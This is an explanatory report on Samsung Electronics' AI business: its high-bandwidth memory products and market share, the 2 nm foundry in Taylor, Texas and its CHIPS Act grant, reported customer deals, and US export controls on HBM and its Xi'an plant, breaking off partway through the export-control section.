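# Samsung Electronics in AI: memory chips, the Texas fab, export controls and the Seoul safety commitments

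## What does Samsung supply to AI, and how does its high-bandwidth memory work?

Samsung Electronics, based in Suwon, South Korea, makes phones, televisions, home appliances and semiconductors. It is the world's largest maker of DRAM, the fast working memory of computers, which loses its contents when the power goes off. It supplies AI data centres with three main products: ordinary DRAM for servers, solid-state drives for storage, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the processors that train and run AI models. HBM is the scarcest and most specialised of the three, and the one Samsung struggled with until recently.

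Samsung has two main divisions, Device Solutions for chips and Device eXperience for phones, televisions and appliances. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, or 99% of the company's total operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion), according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Device eXperience lost 0.8 trillion won, according to a Korean breakdown of the results, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026). The display subsidiary and Harman, which makes car electronics and audio equipment, made up the difference. A year earlier, the whole company reported an operating profit of 12.2 trillion won (Samsung, 2025).

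Nearly all the chip division's revenue comes from memory. The division also designs some processors and runs a foundry, a business that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. In this report, a fab is a chip factory, and yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (4 nm, 2 nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

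### Why an AI processor needs memory beside it

AI processors do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers they need. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every token the processor has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from memory.

If a hypothetical model's weights fill 30 gigabytes, memory that delivers 1.2 terabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds to read them all, so one user can get at most 40 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. At 3.0 terabytes a second, the read takes 10 milliseconds and the limit rises to 100 tokens a second. Operators partly get around this by serving many users from a single read of the weights, but each user's conversation has its own working data, which must also be read from memory. AMD, which designs AI processors and works with Samsung on memory,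 describes bandwidth and power efficiency as increasingly critical to the performance of whole systems.

In an ordinary server, the DRAM sits on modules several centimetres from the processor, and the circuit board has room for a limited number of wires between them. HBM removes most of that distance. The maker thins the DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon with a circuit on it), stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them, and links them with vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias. A base die at the bottom of the stack connects the DRAM to the processor. The stack goes into the same package as the processor, usually on a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. This allows thousands of very short wires between the memory and the processor, instead of a few hundred long ones.

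Stacking is hard on yield, because one bad layer can spoil eleven good ones. Suppose each layer comes through assembly intact 99% of the time. A 12-layer stack then works 0.99¹² of the time, or about 89%. Drop the figure to 97% per layer and only 69% of stacks work. (These are illustrative numbers; the makers keep the real ones to themselves.)

The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data connections times the speed of each one, divided by 8 to convert bits to bytes. Samsung (2026) gives both numbers in its announcement of HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

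- HBM3E: 1,024 connections × 9.6 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 1,229 gigabytes per second, about 1.2 terabytes.
- HBM4: 2,048 connections × 11.7 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 2,995 gigabytes per second, about 3.0 terabytes.

So most of the gain comes from doubling the connections, and the rest from running each one 22% faster. Samsung advertises 3.3 terabytes per second, a 2.7-fold improvement, but that is at the top speed of 13 gigabits per second per connection (2,048 × 13 ÷ 8 = 3,328 gigabytes per second). At 11.7 gigabits, which Samsung describes as the consistent speed, the improvement is about 2.4-fold. That speed is still well above the industry standard of 8 gigabits, which would give about 2.0 terabytes per second.

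Doubling the connections also increases power use and heat inside a package that already runs hot. Samsung says HBM4 is 40% more power-efficient than HBM3E and sheds heat 30% better. Customers have to test whether that holds inside their own processors, and Samsung had done badly in this kind of test before.

### How Samsung fell behind

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, tests each supplier's HBM before buying in volume, a process the industry calls qualification. Even with a working product and a large factory, a memory maker may sell almost nothing to a willing customer until the tests are over.

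SK hynix, Samsung's South Korean rival, became a key supplier of HBM3 and HBM3E to Nvidia, while Samsung fell behind. In May 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Samsung's HBM was failing Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption. Samsung denied this and said testing was going to plan, but doubts lasted well into 2025. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics begins HBM4 shipping for 1st time* (2026) attributes the market struggles of Samsung's HBM3E to yield problems and says the chip division held back official HBM announcements for over a year.

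The delay let SK hynix pass Samsung in total memory revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2025. SK hynix took in 21.8 trillion won to Samsung's 21.2 trillion, according to Counterpoint Research figures in SemiMedia's *SK Hynix overtakes Samsung in memory revenue amid AI-driven HBM demand* (2025). Those totals include NAND, the storage memory in solid-state drives, so HBM was determining which company led the entire memory business.

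By late September 2025, analysts expected Samsung's HBM3E to win key customer certifications. *"Thank You, Memory" Samsung Electronics Achieves Highest-Ever Quarterly Revenue* (Financial News, 2025) reported that, as of 30 October, Samsung was officially supplying HBM3E to Nvidia and other large customers. This was late in HBM3E's life, as Samsung was already sending out samples of its successor, HBM4.

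### The gamble on HBM4

Samsung used new technology in both kinds of die for HBM4, the next generation, although a conventional design might have been a safer way to prove that it could deliver on time. On 12 February 2026 it announced that it had begun mass production of HBM4 and shipped it to customers, which it called an industry first.

Samsung chose a process called 1c for the DRAM dies, the sixth generation of what the industry calls 10-nanometre-class DRAM. SK hynix stayed with the fifth generation, 1b, for stability. A finer process fits more data into the same area and helps with speed and power. But 박 (2026) explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* that stable yields are harder to get from a new process than from one with a record in mass production. This was a real risk for Samsung, whose previous HBM generation had struggled with yield.

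Samsung's own foundry makes the base die on its 4 nm process. The memory and foundry teams can therefore design the dies together, which Samsung presents as an advantage over companies that make only memory. Relying on both businesses also means that a problem in either can delay the product. Sang Joon Hwang, the head of memory development, said that Samsung "took the leap" instead of using proven designs.

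Samsung claimed stable HBM4 yields from the outset, with no redesign, but its February announcement gave no percentage and named no customer. In October it told investors that the 4 nm base die had reached a yield on a par with the best in its foundry's history, even though mass production was at an early stage. Outsiders can check these claims only against deliveries, and for a while the reports of deliveries were inconsistent. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Plants the HBM4 Flag First... World's First Mass Shipments to Nvidia* reported that the February shipments went to Nvidia. Five months later Wang (2026), in *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*, relayed a Korean report that Nvidia had placed no volume order for HBM4 and had paid only for evaluation samples.

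Samsung was selling HBM4 in volume by the third quarter. HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and reached 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, a Korean account of the October earnings call. Wang (2026), in *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4*, cites an estimate that HBM4 base dies took up 50–60% of Samsung's 4 nm capacity in August, which the foundry could otherwise sell to outside customers. These figures don't show how much of the HBM4 went to Nvidia.

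Samsung's chip chief has told executives not to treat HBM4 as proof of a complete recovery, Wang (2026) reported in August in *Samsung faces tougher HBM4E test after HBM4 comeback*. The next generation, HBM4E, will be harder to make at scale. Samsung shipped the first 12-layer samples on 29 May 2026, ahead of its plan for the second half of the year, and intends to start mass production in the first half of 2027. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Korean newspaper report, HBM4E passed Nvidia's tests at the end of September, though Samsung had not confirmed this. The reported speed is 14 gigabits per second per connection, or 3.6 terabytes per second across 2,048 connections.

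Samsung has reportedly agreed to have the Taiwanese foundry TSMC make, on a 3 nm process, the base dies for the custom HBM4E that Nvidia wants, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*. If that is right, it weakens the argument for doing everything in-house, because Samsung would be relying on its main foundry competitor for the bottom layer of the stack at the request of the market's most important customer.

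### Who leads, and who is counting

SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue by quarter.

| Quarter | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 15% | 64% | 21% |
| July–September 2025 | 23% | 56% | 21% |
| October–December 2025 | 22% | 57% | 21% |
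| January–March 2026 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| April–June 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% |

These are a research firm's estimates, and they get revised. SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025) gave earlier Counterpoint figures for the second quarter of 2025, with Samsung at 17% and SK hynix at 62%. A two-point difference is minor, and Samsung's jump from 21% to 33% in a single quarter is far too large to be explained by such revisions.

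It is less clear whether Samsung has since taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, up 33% from the previous quarter, and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11%. According to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), Bernstein used South Korean export statistics by region. It treated HBM exports from South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, as Samsung's, and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi as SK hynix's. This is a clever way to compare two secretive businesses, but exports in a given month are not the same as sales.

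The second-quarter starting point is also a problem. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level that quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, but Counterpoint put SK hynix's share at one and a half times Samsung's. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares still leaves SK hynix comfortably ahead in the third quarter.

Samsung's statement to investors implies a lower share than Bernstein's estimate. The company said it had met its goal of an HBM share equal to its share of the DRAM market, which was about 38%. If Micron kept its 18%, that would leave SK hynix with about 44%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027, and the bank UBS forecasts a narrow Samsung lead that year, 41% to 39%, measured in bits shipped. Samsung was probably close behind SK hynix in the autumn of 2026 and gaining. SK hynix argues that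 rivals cannot quickly copy its record on yield, quality and customer trust (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*).

### What three suppliers mean for the growth of AI computing

HBM is in short supply, which matters more to buyers than how the suppliers rank. Samsung says it has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, at its target prices, and that customers keep asking for more. It has signed multi-year memory contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with another ten, including data-centre operators and makers of phones, cars and network equipment. It wants such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity by 2030.

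Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028. New fabs take time to build and equip, and the dies for HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, are larger and need more wiring steps, so the same factory produces fewer of them. As a seller, Samsung has an incentive to exaggerate a shortage, and it attributed its 2028 outlook to market research firms, so its forecast adds little independent evidence to theirs. But price data also point to tight supply. Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), show global DRAM revenue up 369% from a year earlier while the number of bits shipped grew by only about 4%, which means buyers paid around four and a half times as much per bit.

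HBM was not the main cause. Its revenue roughly doubled over the year, while revenue from DDR, the standard server and PC memory, grew sixfold. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which run programs and use tools, and so need many more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the AI accelerators. It says cloud data centres used to install four GPUs for every CPU, now install two, and are heading towards one. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU socket comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

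HBM therefore competes with plain DRAM for the same factories. When signal timing problems in SK hynix's HBM4 delayed its qualification, the company moved some capacity to conventional memory, according to the research firm TrendForce. HBM prices had meanwhile fallen year on year, and Counterpoint expects them to rise sharply in 2027 to catch up, as ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports. Prices probably have to rise for manufacturers to keep giving HBM factory capacity.

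An accelerator designed around HBM can't ship without it, so the output of three memory makers limits how many of these accelerators companies can build in a given year, however much money AI companies raise. If one of the three falls short, buyers have only two others to turn to, and Samsung's long wait over HBM3E shows that replacing a supplier can take a long time. No fourth supplier is close. The Chinese maker CXMT has about 9% of DRAM revenue but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM table. US export controls bar Samsung from selling HBM to China.

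Designers can make the memory supply go a little further by using shorter stacks. Twenty-four DRAM dies make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer ones. Since the connections to the processor stay the same, each shorter stack can keep its full bandwidth, but it has a third less capacity, so a large model needs more processors to hold it. In August, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix for more 8-layer stacks to balance heat, packaging yield and the availability of memory. Both companies were aiming for volume shipments of the 8-layer version in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026).

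Memory supply is expected to grow slowly. TrendForce expects DRAM shipments to rise in the fourth quarter of 2026 as makers add capacity and move to finer processes, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). It still forecasts that DRAM prices, including HBM, will rise another 15–20%, an increase limited by long-term contracts that cap the price of about half of all purchases. Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, but Counterpoint does not expect the industry's major new fabs to start production until 2028.

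## What is Samsung building in Texas, for whom, and with whose money?

Samsung is building a foundry complex for 2 nm chips in Taylor, a small city near Austin, Texas. The first fab is close to starting up and should reach volume production in 2027. Its main known customer is Tesla. The US government has promised up to $4.745 billion towards an investment of more than $37 billion. If the fabs succeed, AI companies will have a second place to get their most advanced processors made, but the fabs belong to a part of Samsung that has been losing ground for years.

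### A distant second to TSMC

TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung ranked second with 5.9%, just ahead of China's SMIC at 5.4%. Samsung's share fell from 11.5% in the second quarter of 2024 (The Asia Business Daily, *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*) to 7.3% in the second quarter of 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *TSMC Surpasses 70% Global Foundry Market Share... Samsung Sees Slight Decline*).

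Samsung's foundry sales also fell in absolute terms over those two years, from at least $3.7 billion a quarter (11.5% of the top ten foundries' quarterly sales in 2024) to $3.26 billion, even with the new work on HBM base dies. The top ten's combined sales rose by two-thirds, from $32.0 billion to $53.5 billion a quarter. Samsung doesn't publish its foundry's profit, but 권 reported that analysts presume the foundry was still losing money in the third quarter of 2026.

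The technology gap looks smaller than the revenue gap. Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) forecast that TSMC's first would not arrive until the third. Samsung's was the Exynos 2600, its own phone processor. Large AI processors are harder to make, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the yield, or share of chips that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of 1 cm² chips work, but only 20% of 8 cm² chips do. Designers reduce this loss by adding spare circuits. Counterpoint Research describes a better 2 nm yield as the Samsung foundry's major target.

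AI companies are interested in Samsung anyway, because TrendForce found that demand for AI processors had filled TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines. Investors quoted in TechNews' *台積電產能滿載效應浮現，三星傳搶下 Anthropic AI 晶片代工* (2026) saw some AI chips moving to a second source as a result. Moving a chip to Samsung means redoing much of the physical design and testing, because each process has its own rules for laying out a circuit. Companies therefore have to choose a second supplier years before they need it.

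In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the risk of relying on a handful of companies, mainly in East Asia, for the processors and memory behind much of its computing (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*). Using Samsung's South Korean fabs reduces a company's dependence on TSMC, but not on the region. A Samsung fab in Texas reduces dependence on both, which is why the US government wanted one. When the Commerce Department made its award in December 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, called advanced chips "essential to AI and national security" and promised a steady domestic supply.

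### A fab that waited for customers

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021 as a $17 billion project and planned to start production in the second half of 2024. It missed that date in large part because it had too few customers. Machines account for most of a fab's cost, so a company without orders has good reason to finish the building but delay installing them. In 2024, after repeated delays, Samsung reportedly decided to withdraw staff from the site, according to DatacenterDynamics.

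In April 2024 Samsung planned to make both 4 nm and 2 nm chips in Taylor, but by December it had dropped 4 nm. The change made commercial sense, because a company designing an AI chip for 2027 would probably want the newest process. It also meant opening a new factory, far from Samsung's main engineering base in South Korea, with a process the company had not yet mastered there.

Tesla gave the fab its anchor order in July 2025. The $16.5 billion contract covers AI6, Tesla's next-generation self-driving chip, which Samsung will make in Taylor, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로*. The contract is worth about five quarters of Samsung's foundry revenue at the mid-2026 rate, but less than half of what Samsung plans to spend in Texas, so the complex needs other large customers.

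In October 2026 Samsung told investors that the first fab's clean room was running and that machines were arriving. It plans to start operating the fab by the end of the year and to begin full production in 2027. The press report *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) puts the start in the middle or second half of December. In a trial run, engineers put test wafers through the machines to find faults. Customers normally get usable chips only after months of further adjustment.

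Samsung also plans a second fab. It said in July that its advanced capacity was not growing as fast as demand, so it was preparing to break ground by the end of 2026 and aimed for mass production in 2030 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). By August it was asking equipment suppliers to prepare for safety compliance, according to Korean press reports cited by Wang (2026) in *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens*.

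The evidence that construction has started is weaker. 권 traces the news to a November LinkedIn post by an account that follows the US construction industry, although local media had also given November as the start date. According to the post, the building will cover about 2.7 million square feet, roughly 50% more than the first. Samsung is considering yet another fab as customers ask about 1.4 nm, the next node, but it has given no site or schedule.

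### What the US government promised

The grant comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the programme, published preliminary terms with Samsung on 15 April 2024. The final award, which NIST announced on 20 December 2024, was smaller in almost every respect.

| | Preliminary terms, April 2024 | Final award, December 2024 |
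|---|---|---|
| Grant | up to $6.4 billion | up to $4.745 billion |
| Samsung's investment | more than $40 billion | more than $37 billion |
| Production fabs in Taylor | two, for 4 nm and 2 nm | two, for 2 nm |
| Research fab in Taylor | yes | yes |
| Packaging plant in Taylor | yes | no |
| Construction jobs | over 17,000 | about 12,000 |
| Manufacturing jobs | over 4,500 | over 3,500 |

Both versions also support an expansion of Samsung's older fab in Austin, which will make specialised chips for aerospace, defence and cars.

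A Commerce spokesperson said the department had changed the award "to align with market conditions and the scope of the investment", according to Shepardson (2024), in *US finalizes up to $6.35 billion in chips awards*. The smaller investment explains only part of the cut. The grant fell by 26% and the investment by about 8%, so the government's contribution dropped from roughly 16% of the total to 13%. The two would have shrunk in proportion only if the original investment, described as "more than $40 billion", had been about $50 billion.

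The loss of the packaging plant hurts AI supply, because the plant would have produced HBM and packages that place memory beside a processor. Without it, the award supports making processors in Texas but not the memory they need, and Samsung's HBM will keep coming from South Korea.

Samsung said in 2024 that it would also claim a federal tax credit of up to 25% of its qualifying capital spending. On $37 billion, that is at most $9.25 billion, nearly twice the grant. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35% for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. This may be one reason Samsung wanted to break ground on the second fab before the year was out.

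The Commerce Department pays the grant in instalments as Samsung reaches milestones in construction, technology, production and sales. NIST's *Samsung Electronics (Texas)* lists these terms but gives no running total of payments. Taylor had not started volume production by early December 2026, so the instalments tied to output and sales should not have fallen due, and the government probably still holds a good part of the money. Paying in instalments protects taxpayers from paying in full for an idle fab, but it also meant that the grant gave Samsung limited help in the years when the fab had few orders.

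The money comes with restrictions. The Samsung subsidiary that receives it agreed not to buy back shares for five years, with some exceptions, and must observe limits on sharing intellectual property. The CHIPS Act also bars recipients from materially expanding chip production in China for ten years, with exceptions for existing plants that make older kinds of chip. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules set the threshold for advanced plants at a 5% increase in capacity, and the department can reclaim the grant if a company breaks the rule. The limit on expansion matters more to Samsung than to most recipients because Samsung makes a large share of its storage memory in Xi'an, China.

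In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, explored having the government take shares in companies with CHIPS grants, including Samsung. The government took a stake of about 10% in Intel that month, partly by converting unpaid grants into shares. NIST describes Samsung's award as direct funding and lists no government stake, but those terms date from 2024, so they don't rule out a later agreement.

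### Who has ordered 2 nm chips

Apart from Tesla's, most of the business under discussion is unconfirmed. Samsung says it won 2 nm orders from large cloud companies and from AI and high-performance computing customers in both the second and third quarters of 2026, but it hasn't named them. It expects the number of its 2 nm projects to more than double over the year, and high-performance computing to bring in more than half of its foundry revenue in 2027.

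The biggest announcement was a July 2026 agreement with Broadcom, an American firm that designs custom AI chips for other companies. The two companies agreed to work together on memory, chips at 2 nm and below, and packaging, and valued the deal at $200 billion. Leong (2026), in *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips*, says it runs through 2030. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding, according to 고 (2026) in *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조 규모 '반도체 동맹'···2나노·HBM 맞손*. Such a memorandum is normally a statement of intent and not a firm order, although Leong's headline calls the deal a contract.

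Memory probably accounts for most of the $200 billion, because the total averages about $44 billion a year over four and a half years, while Samsung's whole foundry business earns about $13 billion a year. Even a modest foundry share would matter, since Broadcom had relied heavily on TSMC, according to 고 (2026), in *이재용 '선밸리 영업' 통했나···삼성, 브로드컴과 '2나노 동맹'*. Broadcom can also bring AI developers to Samsung. OpenAI chose Broadcom in 2024 to design its first chip, and Anthropic has reportedly done the same.

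Reports that Samsung would make a chip for Anthropic became firmer over the summer and autumn, but none confirmed an order. In early July, The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* cited three people with direct knowledge of the project, who described early-stage work. Anthropic had not committed to a design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, a Korean outlet reported that Samsung had decided to take the order, according to *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026). In August, Anthropic was building its own chip design team, Wang (2026) reported in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*.

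According to Design & Reuse's October report, *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*, Broadcom is designing an accelerator for Anthropic on Samsung's 2 nm process, with a first run of about 200,000 chips. Each would perform around 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, draw 1,300 watts and carry 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E. Custom chip projects usually run to millions of units, so Anthropic may be testing the idea before committing to it. Even so, the 200,000 chips would draw 260 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking.

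Those specifications are a little odd, because the chip would do about twice the work of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor, for nearly twice the power, which is little gain in efficiency for a much newer process. The report describes Samsung as possibly "on the verge" of a deal. HardverFokusz.hu's *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026), apparently working from the same account, adds that Samsung would make the chip in South Korea. If so, Anthropic would gain a second foundry but no protection from a crisis in East Asia.

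Samsung also invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, alongside SK hynix and Micron. Meta was reportedly in talks with Samsung in July, and Google was considering Samsung to make some of its AI processors. Industry sources thought Samsung's foundry backlog could approach 50 trillion won, or about $33 billion, according to *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals* (Wang, 2026). Tesla's contract would make up half of that.

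### Did the grant bring the fab?

One argument for the subsidy is its timing. Samsung signed the final award seven months before the Tesla contract, when Taylor had no announced customer of that size and Samsung could still have walked away. Signing committed it to two production fabs, with all the facilities due to operate by 2030. When Tesla wanted American capacity, Samsung already had a building it could equip within about two years. This head start could also help Samsung attract AI developers. 钟 cites industry analysts who contrast Taylor's 2027 start with TSMC's 2 nm lines, which customers have reportedly booked into 2028 or 2029.

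On the other hand, Samsung was promised an even larger grant in April 2024 and still delayed the project. The government then cut its offer by a quarter, but the project recovered once Tesla signed and TSMC ran short of capacity. TSMC's plans also suggest that demand can drive much of the investment. It is considering a $22.6 billion fab about 130 kilometres from Taylor, for chips at 2 nm and below, and has asked for local property tax relief worth an estimated $354 million, or 1.6% of the cost. TSMC has not yet decided whether to build. It calls the local relief a major condition, though the federal tax credit may matter more to it.

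Customer demand seems to have determined when the Taylor fab would open, while public money had more influence on where Samsung built it. Even with grants, Samsung could not fill the fab until customers wanted its chips. But demand for 2 nm chips does not guarantee production in Texas, because Samsung can also make them in South Korea, as it reportedly would for Anthropic. The second fab does not settle whether customers or public money mattered more, since it was already part of the 2024 award and Samsung's target of production in 2030 leaves little room for another delay.

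## What do US export controls stop Samsung from selling and making?

US export controls bar Samsung from selling standalone HBM to Chinese companies, though HBM inside an approved processor can still reach China. Under the controls, Samsung's storage-memory plant in Xi'an, China, needs yearly US permission for tools. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also required licences for many of the advanced chips that Samsung's foundry makes for Chinese designers. The lost HBM sales cost Samsung little at the moment because other customers want every stack it can make. Xi'an is the bigger worry because Samsung can't move the factory.

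### How American law reaches a Korean factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. US export law normally covers goods that come from the United States or pass through it. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the law to goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule has several versions, each for particular products, buyers or destinations. The version for advanced computing matters most to Samsung's chip sales.

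US export controls can apply to a memory stack that Samsung makes in South Korea and ships to Shanghai. The stack must be on the US list of controlled computing products and must also meet one of two conditions. Either it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where a major piece of equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. If the controls apply, Samsung checks whether the stack needs a licence for that destination and buyer.

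Almost every modern fab meets the equipment test. When BIS extended a related version of the rule in 2024, it said US tools were so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one. To fall outside the rule, Samsung would have to remove American equipment from its production lines, which no maker of advanced memory has done.

US export controls can apply to a Samsung sale even if South Korean law allows it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a company that breaks the rules or cut it off from American goods, and Samsung needs American tools in its fabs and American customers for its high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

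### The memory ban

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) was the first BIS rule to control HBM as a product in its own right. It took effect on 2 December 2024, but memory makers had until 31 December to comply with the HBM part. BIS reasoned that China's own AI processors relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's attempt to build an independent AI chip industry.

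The control depends on memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. If the stack sits inside a package, the exporter uses the package's area. Anything above 2 needs a licence. BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers use more stacks of a smaller size at little extra cost.

The threshold is low enough to cover HBM2E, which is two generations older than HBM3E. An HBM2E stack with 1,024 connections at 3.6 gigabits per second each delivers about 460 gigabytes per second. Over an area of roughly 110 mm², that is about 4.2 gigabytes per second per mm², more than double the limit. HBM3E with the same area would reach about 11. An ordinary DDR5 chip that delivers 13 gigabytes per second from a 100 mm² package reaches 0.13, so the rule doesn't cover standard server memory. BIS said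 that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

The licence requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and shipments elsewhere to companies headquartered in those places. By default, BIS refuses licences for shipments to these companies, but approves them when the buyer is, for example, the Chinese plant of a company headquartered outside those places.

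A licence exception is also available, but it offers Samsung very little. It covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per mm², or less than 363 gigabytes per second for a 110 mm² stack. HBM2E is too fast to qualify. For slower memory, the designer of the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site, which cannot be a site in China that also makes advanced chips. If an outside packager's count of HBM units differs from the seller's by more than 1%, the seller has to resolve the difference or report it to BIS within 60 days.

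If HBM is packaged with a processor and the combined chip's main function is processing, BIS classes the chip as a processor and applies the performance limits for processors instead of those for HBM. An HBM stack's base die is a logic chip, but it doesn't count as a processor for this purpose.

| What reaches the Chinese buyer | How BIS treats it |
|---|---|
| HBM stack with a density of 3.3 or more | Licence needed, with refusal presumed |
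| HBM stack above 2 but below 3.3 | Same, unless it meets the conditions of the exception |
| HBM packaged with a processor | Limits for the processor apply |
| Ordinary DRAM below 2 | Outside the HBM control |

The treatment of packaged HBM became much more important in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for Nvidia's H200 and comparable processors with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a processor's total memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second to qualify. The H200, with six stacks of HBM3E, delivers about 4,800. BIS will therefore consider letting a Chinese company buy six modern stacks attached to an American processor, but presumes it will refuse a single old stack sold separately, which the company could attach to a Chinese processor. This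 fits BIS's stated aim of holding back Chinese chip production, but does much less to hold back Chinese AI developers who only want computing power.

BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A House committee released the records, which mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any were delivered. All four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Samsung may have made some of the memory in these chips, but the approvals don't identify the memory supplier.

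China was a large market for Samsung's HBM before the ban. In August 2024 Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling it in anticipation of US controls. One of its sources put China's share of Samsung's HBM revenue at about 30% in the first half of that year. When the ban came in December, Reuters carried another estimate of about 20%. Stockpiling probably inflated the earlier figure. Neither figure came from Samsung's accounts, but both suggest that Samsung had much more to lose than SK hynix, which was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia.

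The South Korean government nevertheless expected the effect to be limited, partly because Korean firms could switch to forms of export that the rule still allowed. That was optimistic for Samsung in the short run. In April 2025 Samsung told investors that export controls on AI chips had contributed to a fall in HBM sales. Selling HBM3E to Nvidia was the obvious way to replace those sales, but Samsung was still struggling to get Nvidia's approval.

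### The Xi'an factory

Samsung's complex in Xi'an makes NAND flash for solid-state drives, but no HBM. The plant still matters to AI because AI data centres need large amounts of fast storage for training data and the working files of AI systems. Analysts usually estimate that it produces between a third and 40% of Samsung's NAND.

US export controls threaten Samsung's Xi'an factory by restricting the equipment and parts it can bring in. In October 2022 BIS restricted American tools and parts for plants in China that make advanced chips, including NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells. Samsung got a one-year exemption. In October 2023 BIS gave the factory validated end user (VEU) status, which let suppliers send it approved equipment without a licence for each shipment. The status had no expiry date, so Samsung could plan years ahead.

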